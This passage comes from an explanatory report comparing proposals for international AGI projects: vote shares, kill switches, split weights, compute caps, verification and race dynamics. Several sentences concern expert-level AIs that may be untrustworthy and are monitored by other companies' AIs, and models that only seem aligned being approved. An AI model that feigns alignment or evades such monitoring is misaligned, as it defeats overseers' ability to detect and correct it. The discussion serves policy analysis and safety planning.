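It gives each founder the value of f(x) for a different x. Any six values are enough to work out the whole formula, and setting x to zero then gives k. Three founders could therefore lose their pieces without locking everyone out. Five founders working together would learn nothing about the key, because every possible key would remain equally likely (the real calculation uses a finite set of numbers to ensure this).

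### Counting the votes

The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them, an average of less than 2% each. Countries in good standing would have 10%, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages, though only countries could vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. In the main description of the plan, a major decision would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). If all shares count, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach two thirds of the votes. The other founders' 15 points would bring it to 67%, which is just enough. If one founder with an average share didn't support the decision, the United States would also need votes from countries outside the founding group.

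If companies buy the 23%, those shares carry no votes, so the US would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the voting shares. It is also unclear whether countries in good standing could vote with their 10%. They would own shares, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members.

| Whose shares count | Total voting points | US share of votes | Extra points the US needs for two thirds |
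|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| Everyone's except countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| Everyone's, but companies hold the 23% | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The draft treaty in Forethought's proposal makes votes proportional to shares and gives companies no votes, but it leaves open whether company shares still count towards the total. The most natural meaning of two thirds of the "vote share" is two thirds of the votes that members can cast, which is the worse reading for the allies. More seriously, the draft treaty omits the founders' rule. Without that rule, if companies held all of the 23%, the United States could make every major decision by itself, including amending the treaty.

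This could happen even if companies bought nothing. Buyers would get the 23% in stages, so at first nobody would own it. If unsold shares didn't count, the United States would start with the same 67.5% and keep its two-thirds majority until other countries had bought more than one percentage point. So it might have complete control while the project chose its first company and wrote the AI's basic principles.

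Under the founders' rule, the United States needs five allies for a major decision, and any four allies can block it. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could do so together, as could the other four Five Eyes countries. The nine founders would have 67% of the votes in total. One online critic mistakenly attributed that share to the Five Eyes alone and called the plan a permanent world dictatorship by them. If the eight allies had equal shares, the Five Eyes would have 59.5% and would still need a sixth founder for a major decision. The critic's broader complaint still holds, since the nine founders have less than a tenth of the world's people and no outside country could stop them.

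Intelsat's original rule would also avoid the problem with company shares. It required a set number of votes beyond those of the largest member, so removing others' votes from the total didn't help the United States. The table compares the rules, assuming that the United States had the maximum 40% of the vote in 1973.

| Rule | US votes | Extra votes needed | Share of all other members' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
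| Intelsat, 1964 | 61% | 12.5 points | 32% |
| Intelsat, 1973 | 40% | 26.7 points | 44% |
| Intelsat for AGI, if all shares count | 52% | 14.7 points | 31% |

The allies' power also depends on which decisions count as major. The draft treaty's list includes the choice of company, limits on the AI's principles, the release of models or their weights, and whether a country is in good standing. The limits on principles are partly meant to prevent the AI from being loyal to a single country or person. The project would also need a two-thirds majority to adopt a safety policy for AI development.

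However, the list doesn't include pausing a training run, using the AI for military purposes, or changing the size above which outside training runs need approval. The United States could decide these alone unless the safety policy covered them. The allies would have at most 48% of the votes, so they could never order a pause that the United States opposed. A right to block decisions would help them prevent a reckless release, but if the danger came from the project carrying on as before, only the kill switches would let them stop it.

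### Why the United States might agree

The United States would save money by joining. Suppose the project costs $1 trillion and countries in good standing get their shares free. If the other shareholders pay in proportion to their holdings, the United States pays 52/90 of the cost, or $578 billion. It saves $422 billion but gives up nearly half of the profits. Private investors were already spending hundreds of billions on AI in 2026, so the savings alone probably wouldn't persuade a government that expected enormous profits from AGI.

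Forethought suggests access to talent and chips could matter more. Foreign researchers might be reluctant to help the United States dominate their countries, and some Americans might not want to work for a purely national project, especially under an unpopular president. The allies could give the project first claim on new chips and refuse to sell chips to countries not in good standing, potentially including China and Russia. ASML and TSMC might also expand faster if they had guaranteed orders.

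The allies could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, supply China instead, or ban American AI from their markets. They could also threaten to build their own AGI or to forbid their citizens to work on American projects. MacAskill admits that many of these threats look unlikely now, but thinks countries would behave very differently if they believed they were about to lose all their power. He also thinks the threats need not be very credible, because the allies would ask for so little.

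These arguments depend on what American leaders expect from AI. If they expect it to matter about as much as electricity, sharing the cost may appeal to them, but the allies' most extreme threats won't be believable. If they expect an intelligence explosion, those threats become more plausible. MacAskill thinks leaders are more likely to hold the first view, although an international project is more likely if they hold the second. But leaders who expect an explosion may also be keener to control AI alone.

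Even the allies' leverage over chips has limits. If an ally stopped selling chip-making machines, future chip production would slow, but the United States would keep the chips it already had. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, also isn't in the founding coalition, so the allies' leverage would depend heavily on the Netherlands.

Some countries might prefer to develop advanced AI without the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers" and cites Airbus and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as precedents. It argues that these countries' strong data protection and reliable legal systems would help them build AI that banks, hospitals and other demanding customers could trust. The partnership might be a good business even if it stayed behind the frontier, but it would work as a threat only if American leaders thought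 it could catch up or cause them serious trouble. Airbus took decades to win most of the market for large airliners.

Most allies have a simpler reason to join. If the United States is going to build AGI anyway, staying out means having no vote and perhaps little access to the technology. In Belfield's US-led allied project, partners could restrain the United States mainly by threatening to leave. MacAskill's plan would give them formal votes as well.

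### Whether the checks would survive AGI

If the project built AGI and the US president decided to take it over, American soldiers could enter the half of the data centres that are in the US. The other founders would have to rely on kill switches and divided weights to stop the takeover.

A kill switch that works by sending a signal to a data centre is easy to defeat, because the people inside can cut the cable. A safer design would make the chips stop unless they regularly received a fresh code from the founders. The United States would then have to break into the hardware before the last code expired, which might take long enough for the others to respond. But a network failure could also stop the project, and a founder could threaten to withhold its code to win an unrelated dispute.

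If each founder could use the switch alone, mistaken shutdowns would be common. If each of nine governments had a 1% chance a year of wrongly shutting the project down, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9% a year. Requiring any two founders to agree would reduce this to about 0.3% if their mistakes were independent. But the more founders have to agree, the easier it is for the United States to protect a takeover by pressuring a few of them.

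MacAskill thinks the United States might reject shared kill switches altogether. Lukas Finnveden suggested a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the allies owned half, they could halve the project's computing power, but the United States would keep the rest. If training compute grows fourfold a year, losing half sets the project back six months (ln 2/ln 4 years). That delay might deter a government that feared a close Chinese competitor, but it wouldn't stop one that already had AGI and a long lead.

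Dividing the weights protects them only while they are in storage. A computer normally has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, and whoever controls the computer may then be able to copy them. Special hardware could make this harder, but a government with physical control of thousands of chips and help from their designers would be a very capable attacker. The founders would also have to be sure that nobody had kept a copy of the complete key. Dividing the weights would probably protect better against a thief, or a government that seized an idle model, than against a host country already running the model.

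The United States might not need to use force, because an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could lock out the allied staff who were supposed to monitor the project's contractors. A treaty could forbid such orders, but under American law Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, and the allies would have no court that could make American officials obey the treaty.

It may or may not be technically possible to enforce members' commitments once one of them has a decisive strategic advantage, and Forethought lists this as an unsolved problem. Intelsat's history doesn't resolve it, because controlling communications satellites never gave the United States enough power to ignore everyone else. Any member could also leave Intelsat on three months' notice after paying what it owed. The draft AGI treaty has no withdrawal clause, so it is unclear what would happen to the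 American data centres, or to the allies' pieces of the key, if the United States left.

The checks could still be worth having. They would turn a quiet abuse of power into an obvious treaty breach, which American courts, officials and engineers might refuse to support. They could also delay a takeover long enough for the allies to cut off chip supplies. The checks would matter most if AI progress is gradual and the United States still needs its partners for years after AGI. If the project reaches superintelligence within months, the allies would rely mostly on American goodwill and on the principles already built into the AI.

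### Restricting only AI that does AI research

The plan's summary bans all frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty lets members approve a large outside run if inspectors can verify that the model won't be able to meaningfully automate AI research. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* gives the reasoning, arguing that AI research is the most worrying capability because it could cause an intelligence explosion.

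The project would therefore have a monopoly only on training runs that were both very large and aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at producing other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered diseases. Companies could still compete to build everything else. They might need permission for each large run, or the law might punish anyone whose large model turned out to be good at AI research. The second option would give companies more freedom, but the authorities might not discover a dangerous model until after it was built.

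Few companies can afford such large runs, so inspectors could test each model at regular intervals during training, and the project could place its own supervisors inside the companies. A company caught cheating might lose the right to train models, and its managers could go to prison. The author argues that the law needn't define every forbidden capability in advance, just as laws against financial fraud don't list every possible fraud.

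Governments would also encourage AI that helped people cope with rapid change, for instance by forecasting, advising on policy, teaching, or finding agreements that benefit both sides. They could offer prizes, give grants or promise in advance to buy systems that passed certain tests. Rivals could have these systems too. If the United States and China both had AI good at finding treaties that benefit both, each would gain from the other having it. Countries outside the project would then have more to lose from a race and less need to build their own frontier models.

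The technical doubts are serious. A company might train a permitted model to write ordinary software and later adapt it for AI research. If the original training used 10²⁷ calculations and the adaptation used 1% as many, the adaptation would use only 10²⁵, far below the limit. Inspectors would have to judge what a model could do after further training as well as what it could do when tested. They would also have to worry about anyone who later obtained its weights.

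Better algorithms create another loophole. If the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ calculations today will take about 10²⁶ in two years. The draft treaty lets the project change the limit, but a lower limit would cover more companies, and the plan's claim that enforcement is manageable depends on covering only a handful.

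One reader doubted anyone could draw a clear line around AI that can meaningfully do AI research by itself. The comparison with fraud doesn't fully answer this, because most honest companies can tell when they are far from committing fraud, but a company could cross this line just by making its model a better programmer. The author accepts that the technical problems may be too difficult, but thinks the benefits of helpful AI could justify a slightly higher risk from dangerous AI.

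If the separation works, the project would concentrate much less power, because companies outside it would still have advanced AI and expert staff. But the project would keep the capability most likely to produce a decisive strategic advantage, so the founders' votes and kill switches would matter just as much as under a monopoly covering more models.

### How confident MacAskill is

MacAskill describes the plan as a way to make the idea concrete enough to criticise, and expects many of its details to be wrong. He published it unfinished and doesn't plan to continue this line of research. Besides the concentration of power, he worries that such an organisation would be very unusual and might make slow or bad decisions.

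One reader thought the concern about concentrated power was exaggerated, because a single company might pull ahead anyway. Even if several stayed level, their chief executives could all be Americans with similar opinions, whereas the leaders of nine countries would be more likely to disagree. This is a good reason to prefer nine governments to one company, but it is less persuasive if the United States can outvote the other eight, since the number of governments matters only when the project needs their consent.

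Another reader asked about the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, and suggested that it failed because the arms race it was meant to prevent had already begun. Intelsat avoided a similar problem by going ahead without the Soviet Union, and MacAskill's project could start without China. But Intelsat could work without the Soviet Union because the Soviet satellite network remained small. A coalition without China would still need China to accept limits on its AI, and China would have to decide whether the benefits of good standing were worth giving up its own frontier projects.

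MacAskill is also unhappy that the founding members represent so few people, and calls the arrangement unjust to most of the world. He defends it because it may be the only feasible alternative to one country making all the decisions. That defence holds only if the allies have real power over the most important decisions. At a minimum, the treaty would have to include the founders' rule that the present draft omits, and it would need to cover pauses and military uses as well as the release of finished models.

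## Two global treaties: one exclusive developer or several supervised ones

MacAskill's coalition could start without China and try to persuade it to join later. Two other plans would have the United States and China limit AI together from the start. Both aim for slower development under supervision. The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would allow only one developer of advanced AI in the world, while *AI 2040: Plan A* would keep several companies in several countries and let governments check on one another.

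### A worldwide monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argue in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that inspecting finished models isn't enough, because a model could become dangerous during training. They say someone has to watch each training run and be able to stop it, which they think requires one central facility and a ban on advanced development everywhere else.

The proposal would ban outside training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Member countries would require cloud providers, which already track the size of their customers' jobs, to block anything larger. Members would also keep a directory of AI chips and stop selling chips or chip-making equipment to countries that didn't join or broke the rules. Companies could still build narrow systems for tasks such as medical imaging and fraud detection.

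The limit is about a twentieth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4, going by Berg and Ho's figures. An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations per second. If 1,000 of them run at 40% of their maximum speed, they reach the limit in

10²⁴/(1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days

Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model in 2023. Many more can now rent 1,000 H100s. The consortium's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, like the limit in MacAskill's plan, would have to fall as algorithms improved. At the same threefold improvement each year, the equivalent limit after three years would be about 4 × 10²² FLOP, which fewer than 40 H100s could reach in a month. The consortium would have to police a growing number of organisations or let outsiders build steadily better models.

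The consortium would start with models about as capable as the best existing ones, and redesign them so that researchers could understand them and limit what they do. It would build something more capable only after proving the current design safe, and would stop if it couldn't. Safer designs would probably perform worse at first, which would put a company with competitors at a disadvantage but wouldn't matter to a monopoly.

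This research could itself be dangerous, because a method for getting the same performance from a much smaller model could also be used to make the largest models far more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose that the consortium vet its results before sharing them, even with member countries.

Under the MAGIC proposal, the facility would be among the most secure on Earth, cut off from the internet and located in a neutral country such as Singapore. Staff would do compartmentalised work, face prison for leaking secrets and agree not to join similar projects after leaving. The proposal cites the Manhattan Project as evidence that this can work, because that project hid its purpose from the public while employing about 130,000 people. But Soviet spies infiltrated it and sent Moscow details of the bomb's design. Keeping secrets would be harder for MAGIC, since rival governments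 would be members and some of their citizens would work there.

Every country could join and share the benefits, but only carefully selected people would do the most sensitive research, to protect secrets. The first benefits would probably be scientific discoveries that cost little to share, such as new medical treatments. General-purpose AI might later bring in enormous profits, but the proposal has no formula for dividing them and no voting rules. Hausenloy and colleagues also don't address whether governments would accept the plan. They imagine the United States and a few other countries imposing national bans first and then turning these into a treaty.

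### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed a similar monopoly for atomic energy in 1946. That March, a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could still use atomic energy in safer ways, such as in small research reactors.

The committee considered letting countries run their own plants under inspection, but thought this would fail. Inspectors would have to work out whether a legal plant was secretly helping to make a bomb, while its government had a strong incentive to mislead them. If only the authority could run such plants, any plant run by a country would be a violation. The committee also wanted to spread the authority's plants among countries, so that no government could gain a large advantage by seizing the ones on its territory.

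Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto.

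At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan couldn't take effect without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The two sides disagreed mainly about who should take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed before it could check whether anyone was cheating. A better compromise might not have helped, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb and may have been unwilling to give it up on any terms.

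An AI monopoly would face a similar problem with the models that American companies already have. The companies could hand over the weights, but China could not be sure that nobody had kept a copy. MAGIC would also take away the American companies' lead, so the United States would have to give up more at the start than Baruch offered.

### The deal in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes year by year how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the project, discusses it in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). The authors put the chance that governments will do something like this at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even if they did, there would be roughly a 15% chance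 of total catastrophe.

The deal begins with control of AI chips. In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario, explains that only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. The two governments could order these companies to supply only licensed data centres, and send inspectors to the factories. They could find most existing chips (98.5%, the AI Futures Project estimates) by looking for very large data centres and tracing sales records. Companies would then move the chips to sites that both countries could audit.

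There would be two kinds of data centre. Those that serve customers would keep people's conversations private and have slow connections between chips, to make training a model there extremely inefficient. Those used for research would publish a continuous record of their work, including how companies trained and aligned their models. Companies wouldn't publish the weights, because terrorists could then remove a model's safeguards.

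Existing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, would continue to develop AI below a capability ceiling. The two countries would raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount.

| Period | AI development in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | Companies keep racing under modest transparency rules |
| About 2029 | The US and China agree to a deal when AI can already automate some jobs |
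| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models under a rising ceiling |
| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at the level of top human experts |
| 2040 | Governments allow superintelligence after solving the main safety problems |

During the pause, companies would use vast numbers of expert-level AIs to work on alignment. These AIs might not be trustworthy, so they would stay in guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries would monitor them. A single developer could also use different models to monitor one another, but those models would be more likely to share flaws. If alignment were still unsolved in 2040, the pause could continue.

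Life would still change very quickly. In the scenario, countries limit economic growth to one doubling a year, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037.

### Why Plan A keeps several developers

Kokotajlo's main objection to a single project is that AI could eventually do most of the work in the economy and the armed forces, so whoever controlled the only advanced AI would control almost everything. He told Lawfare that having several companies in one country would still be "a monopoly waiting to happen", since the government could nationalise them all. He therefore wants companies in several countries to reach the frontier.

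Even then, a dozen chief executives and three presidents could work together against everyone else. The public research records are meant to make such collusion harder. Suppose a company trained a chatbot with 100 million users to subtly favour one candidate in an election. If the records showed how it had trained the chatbot, rival companies and independent experts could look for the bias. Courts and legislatures could examine a government's AI in the same way. Publishing methods would also help weaker companies catch up, and so keep the number of developers from shrinking.

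Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator, and everyone could see the results. Kokotajlo worries that a small group of officials might lack expertise or be corrupted by companies or politicians. With public records, outsiders could notice if a regulator missed a dangerous experiment or treated similar companies differently.

This is nearly the reverse of MAGIC's approach to information. Hausenloy and colleagues want secrecy because stolen research could help someone build dangerous AI, but secrecy raises the risk that a company or government will abuse its power. Kokotajlo wants openness to reduce that risk, but openness makes it easier for others to build dangerous AI.

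One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought openness would be a fatal mistake, because researchers might find and publish an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware. Limits on large data centres would then be useless. The reader wanted to make it a crime to share advanced AI research with people without a security clearance. Another participant replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute, and a third pointed out that Plan A does try to slow research on algorithms.

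Secrecy also wouldn't keep such a discovery from the American and Chinese officials monitoring each other's laboratories. Each government could then use the algorithm in a small hidden data centre. One of the scenario's authors was open to stricter controls if they became politically possible, but thought they would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe.

### How much a hidden project could achieve

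Plan A doesn't assume that inspectors will find every chip. It relies on a hidden project being too slow to matter. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much compute makes AI research about three times as fast. If the open projects have R times as much compute as the hidden one, they are therefore faster by a factor of

R^(log₁₀ 3) ≈ R^0.48

In the scenario, a secret Chinese project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for research. R is then 200, and the open projects are about 12.5 times as fast. If the open projects could go from automated research to superintelligence in one year, the secret project would need more than 12 years.

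The result depends heavily on how many chips a country can hide. With five million H100s instead of 500,000, the hidden project would need only about four years. An algorithm that made its chips ten times as productive would have the same effect. In *introduction for and reactions to plan a*, a defender of the model replies that sudden breakthroughs that work with so little compute are rare. Even so, one in the 2030s could ruin the plan, and inspectors who count chips would have no warning.

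Compute in the open data centres is also a danger, because it could speed up research if the deal collapsed. Forethought's Tom Davidson compares it to dry tinder. If the world's compute had grown a hundredfold by then, research could go about nine times as fast as before, and a transition to superintelligence that once would have taken a year might take 40 days. That would leave little time to negotiate a new deal.

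The scenario deals with this by making any data centre built after the deal easy to destroy. Each country would have a kill switch for the other's new chips, much like the founders in MacAskill's plan. In case someone found a way around the kill switches, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its new ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could seize the other's data centres without attacking the other's territory, and the owners would probably destroy the chips first. The Acheson committee had a similar reason for proposing to spread atomic plants around the world.

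Using the kill switch would badly harm both sides, because the other country would almost certainly retaliate. Kokotajlo wants it to be harmful so that nobody uses it in an ordinary trade dispute. But the harm would grow as the economy came to depend on AI. By the mid-2030s, when a breakdown would be most dangerous, a government might hesitate to shut down much of the world's production over an ambiguous violation.

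### Whether the two countries would agree

Countries may reject a treaty's terms even if they can verify that everyone is complying. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would gain access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. These concessions make the deal attractive to China, but they are also the ones Washington is most likely to reject. If the United States kept a decisive lead, China would have reason to see the treaty as a way to hold China back.

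Because the United States is ahead, Kokotajlo tentatively expects it to be less willing than China to sign. He thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take the danger of losing control of AI very seriously now, and believe time is on their side. They may want a deal once they realise that their shortage of compute will keep them from catching up before superintelligence arrives. American leaders would have to fear an accident, a war or a dictatorship at home enough to give up a race they expected to win.

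The agreement also lacks a method for settling disputes, according to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of the scenario. American experts might think it is safe to raise the ceiling while Chinese experts disagree. If both countries must consent, either can block the change indefinitely, but if one can go ahead alone, the ceiling would do little to constrain either country. Kokotajlo admits that the scenario leaves open how the negotiations would go and how much power each country would end up with.

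A reader of the project's announcement thought it left out the most obvious political outcome, a US government takeover of the AI companies. American politicians would have no reason to make such a drastic deal with China unless they believed that superintelligence was near and extremely dangerous. In that case, the reader argued, they would probably take over the companies instead of leaving superintelligence in private hands. A takeover would put all the American developers under one president, which Plan A is supposed to prevent.

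After criticism from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. For example, it could require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, instead of the roughly half he thinks they use for research now. The United States could do this without a merger or China's consent, and he estimates that it would slow progress by 25% to 50%.

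### What inspections can replace

A treaty giving MAGIC a monopoly would also need inspectors, to establish where the world's AI chips were and whether anyone outside the consortium was using them for a large training run. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that checking compliance with rules on AI in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. One method would need special monitoring hardware in each data centre, and a jointly verified data centre that could analyse confidential information without revealing it. The AI Futures Project puts the initial hardware cost at under $10 billion, plus 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. Neither sum would be a serious obstacle for the industry.

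The monopoly makes violations easier to recognise. Suppose companies carry out 1,000 large training runs a year, one of which is secretly meant to start an intelligence explosion. A test that wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs will produce about 20 false alarms, even if it also catches the dangerous one. Under MAGIC, all 1,000 runs would be illegal, so inspectors would only have to show that a large run had happened. The Acheson committee made the same argument against inspecting national atomic plants. Plan A's public records would let outside experts try to identify the false alarms, but the experts would have to understand unfamiliar research quickly and agree on what was dangerous.

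If the inspections worked, a ceiling could remove most of the pressure to race, as the common rule does in Gan's model. Companies might still compete to reach each new ceiling first, but a company that arrived early would have to wait for the others.

Inspections are a weaker substitute for a monopoly in preventing accidents. Five companies working just below the ceiling could each make a different mistake. Public records would help them learn from one another, but could also lead them all to adopt the same flawed safety method. Inspections do even less to prevent theft, because spies would still have several targets.

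Several supervised developers could probably maintain the slower pace that the race models identify as the largest safety benefit of a monopoly. They would be less likely to match a monopoly's protection against accidents and theft. Whether these extra risks are worth accepting depends on how dangerous it would be to put all advanced AI under one organisation.

### A global project as the way out of a halt

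The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, so it wants governments to halt development before deciding who may continue. Its 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the compute used in training, track AI chips and restrict dangerous research, but people could keep using current AI.

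According to Finke, the institute's conditions for ending the halt include agreement among experts that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a global AI project that proceeds cautiously under international monitoring. The halt would give countries time to negotiate the project's rules without companies racing meanwhile, whereas MAGIC would need its rules as soon as its ban took effect.

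Finke scores possible conditions for relaxing a halt. Creating a global project scores high on verifiability, since everyone can see whether the project exists. It scores only medium on accuracy, because a project can exist before anyone knows how to build safe AI. It scores low on precedent and on preserving national sovereignty. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness scores higher on accuracy but is harder to verify. Finke gives accuracy the most weight, so creating a project would be a poor reason to resume development without evidence of better safety.

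The project would therefore need further rules about when it could train larger models. Other developers would stay under the original limits, so in practice the halt would become a monopoly. Finke would let countries leave the agreement in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time in which a company has built a large data centre. That might be long enough to respond to an outsider catching up, but a country leaving a global project could take its researchers and their knowledge with it.

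Kokotajlo considers a complete halt reasonable but fears that a new president could abandon it before anyone solves the main safety problems. Alexander compares a halt with nuclear agreements. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow survived for decades before lapsing, while the 2015 deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A long halt would also give hidden projects more time, and better technology would make them cheaper. Plan A accepts more risk in the early 2030s in order to use expert-level AI for safety research while the agreement still holds.

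Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt that this bargain would work. According to Kokotajlo, they think people would approve an AI that only seemed aligned before having trustworthy AI experts to help them. If the researchers are right, the choice between MAGIC and Plan A matters less than whether either could recognise a deceptive model and stop, since a monopoly that tested its models badly would also fail.

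A reader of Astral Codex Ten noted that if the danger turns out to be further away, slowing AI would delay useful inventions for no good reason. This delay would be worst under a complete halt and least serious under Plan A, which lets companies continue up to the ceiling.

### Who would hold power

MAGIC would put the most dangerous research in one institution without specifying who could overrule it. A neutral host such as Singapore would have no army that could take over the world, but it also couldn't defend the facility against a great power. Hausenloy and colleagues mention an alternative, a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories. Each laboratory would choose its own scientific direction, so they would be more likely to notice one another's mistakes, but they would still belong to the same consortium.

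Plan A spreads the technology more widely than the authority to regulate it. The US and China would raise the ceiling together, and Alexander describes other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". If the two governments agreed to favour their own companies or suppress a third country's project, the others could do little to stop them. Kokotajlo also accepts that research transparency alone wouldn't stop a president who wanted to use AI to become a dictator.

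Having several developers wouldn't guarantee a lasting balance either. Alexander gives the example of the American economy growing by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would have grown by a factor of (2.5/2)¹⁰, or about nine. The scenario deals with this by limiting growth and confining AI-driven industry to zones that all the countries can monitor. The treaty would therefore have to control much of the economy as well as AI research.

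Around 2040, the scenario's governments give fully aligned AIs the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of seizing power, while people continue to make ordinary policy. This would create something close to Bostrom's singleton after all. Compared with MAGIC, Plan A would delay that step and give more countries and companies a chance to examine the AI first. But if the AIs only appeared to be aligned, the decade with several developers wouldn't help anyone take the power back.

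### If China or the United States stays out

If China stayed out, MAGIC's members would stop their own companies' frontier AI development while Chinese developers carried on. At its current pace, China would reach today's American frontier in about eight months. If members' export controls cut China's research compute to a tenth, Kokotajlo's rule of thumb suggests catching up would take about two years. The consortium could stay ahead by continuing its own research, but it would then be racing China, much as a single Western project would.

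Plan A says that without a deal, the United States could use up some of its lead by slowing down for a few months, and might also sabotage Chinese projects or tighten controls on chips. Publishing American research would make little sense then, because China could use it without accepting any limits. Kokotajlo thinks that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which copy many of their ideas, but this would help less as Chinese developers got closer to the frontier. In the versions of the scenario without a deal, negotiations fail because the United States won't let China check American compliance.

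If the United States stayed out, none of these treaties could stop the leading companies, and the other countries would have only the limited leverage over chips that MacAskill's coalition has. MAGIC would mostly ban research that its members couldn't yet do, and China would have no reason to accept a limit that its main rival ignored.

A partial version of Plan A would still be useful. Even if China refused to take part, the United States could limit how much compute its companies spent on research and make them publish more about their training. American companies would develop AI more slowly and be easier to supervise. A partial MAGIC would be less useful, because it would concentrate power among its members without stopping the race outside it.

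## Stakes for other countries without a single project

The international plans so far need the United States to accept limits on its AI developers, and some need China to do the same. Other countries could seek a share of AGI's benefits without waiting for such a deal. They could buy shares in the leading companies, which would leave the number of developers unchanged, or pool their resources to build a new developer of their own.

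### Open Global Investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI while people and governments worldwide buy their shares. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. A rough version of this already exists, since foreigners can buy shares in companies such as Alphabet. Bostrom offers the model for comparison with others, is not very confident that it is the best, and intends it to last only until superintelligence.

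His most detailed example is a single American company called AGI Corp. Anyone could buy its Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares would have 10 votes and Class C shares 1,000, and the company might sell these two classes only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI. Foreign governments, including rivals such as China, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% per country. Ideally, charities with a duty to benefit humanity would own a significant part of the company. Its board would meet more often than most and have more resources for overseeing managers.

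The model also works with several companies, and Bostrom doesn't say which version is better. With several, investors could buy shares in all of them and wouldn't need to guess which would reach AGI first.

#### Spreading the benefits

Bostrom argues that open investment would be fairer than a US government project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If some people share something equally and everyone else gets nothing, the coefficient equals the fraction of people who get nothing. A project owned equally by all Americans would exclude 95.8% of the world's people, so its coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is about 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal. Taxes on profits and dividends would spread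 the benefits further.

Open investment compares less favourably with a coalition's project. The nine founders of MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI have about 9% of the world's population, so a project that their citizens owned equally would score about 0.91. The measure also doesn't reflect who is left out. A national project excludes foreigners, rich or poor, while open investment mostly excludes the poor. Bostrom suggests that governments, pension funds and charities could buy shares for poor people, but this would be expensive. At the price on Anthropic's first day of trading, 1% of the company cost about $17.5 billion.

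#### Reducing the motive to race

A country that owned part of the leading company would lose less if that company won. In the 2013 race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, this lowers enmity, which measures how much worse it is for a team to lose to a rival than to win. Suppose two countries each have one developer, and each country owns 20% of the other's. The winner then keeps 80% of the prize and the loser gets 20%, which is a quarter as much, so enmity falls from 1 to 0.75. If each team knows only its own capability, and µ (the importance of capability relative to risk-taking) is 2, the chance of disaster falls from 33% to about 26%.

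But shares divide only the money, and the winner keeps the military power. If that power is half of the prize, the risk falls only to about 30%. Bostrom accepts that investment is "certainly not enough" to make America's rivals give up their own projects now. But he thinks it might make them hurry less, and might persuade them to stop if the danger of racing became overwhelmingly clear.

### Why Bostrom thinks it is more practical

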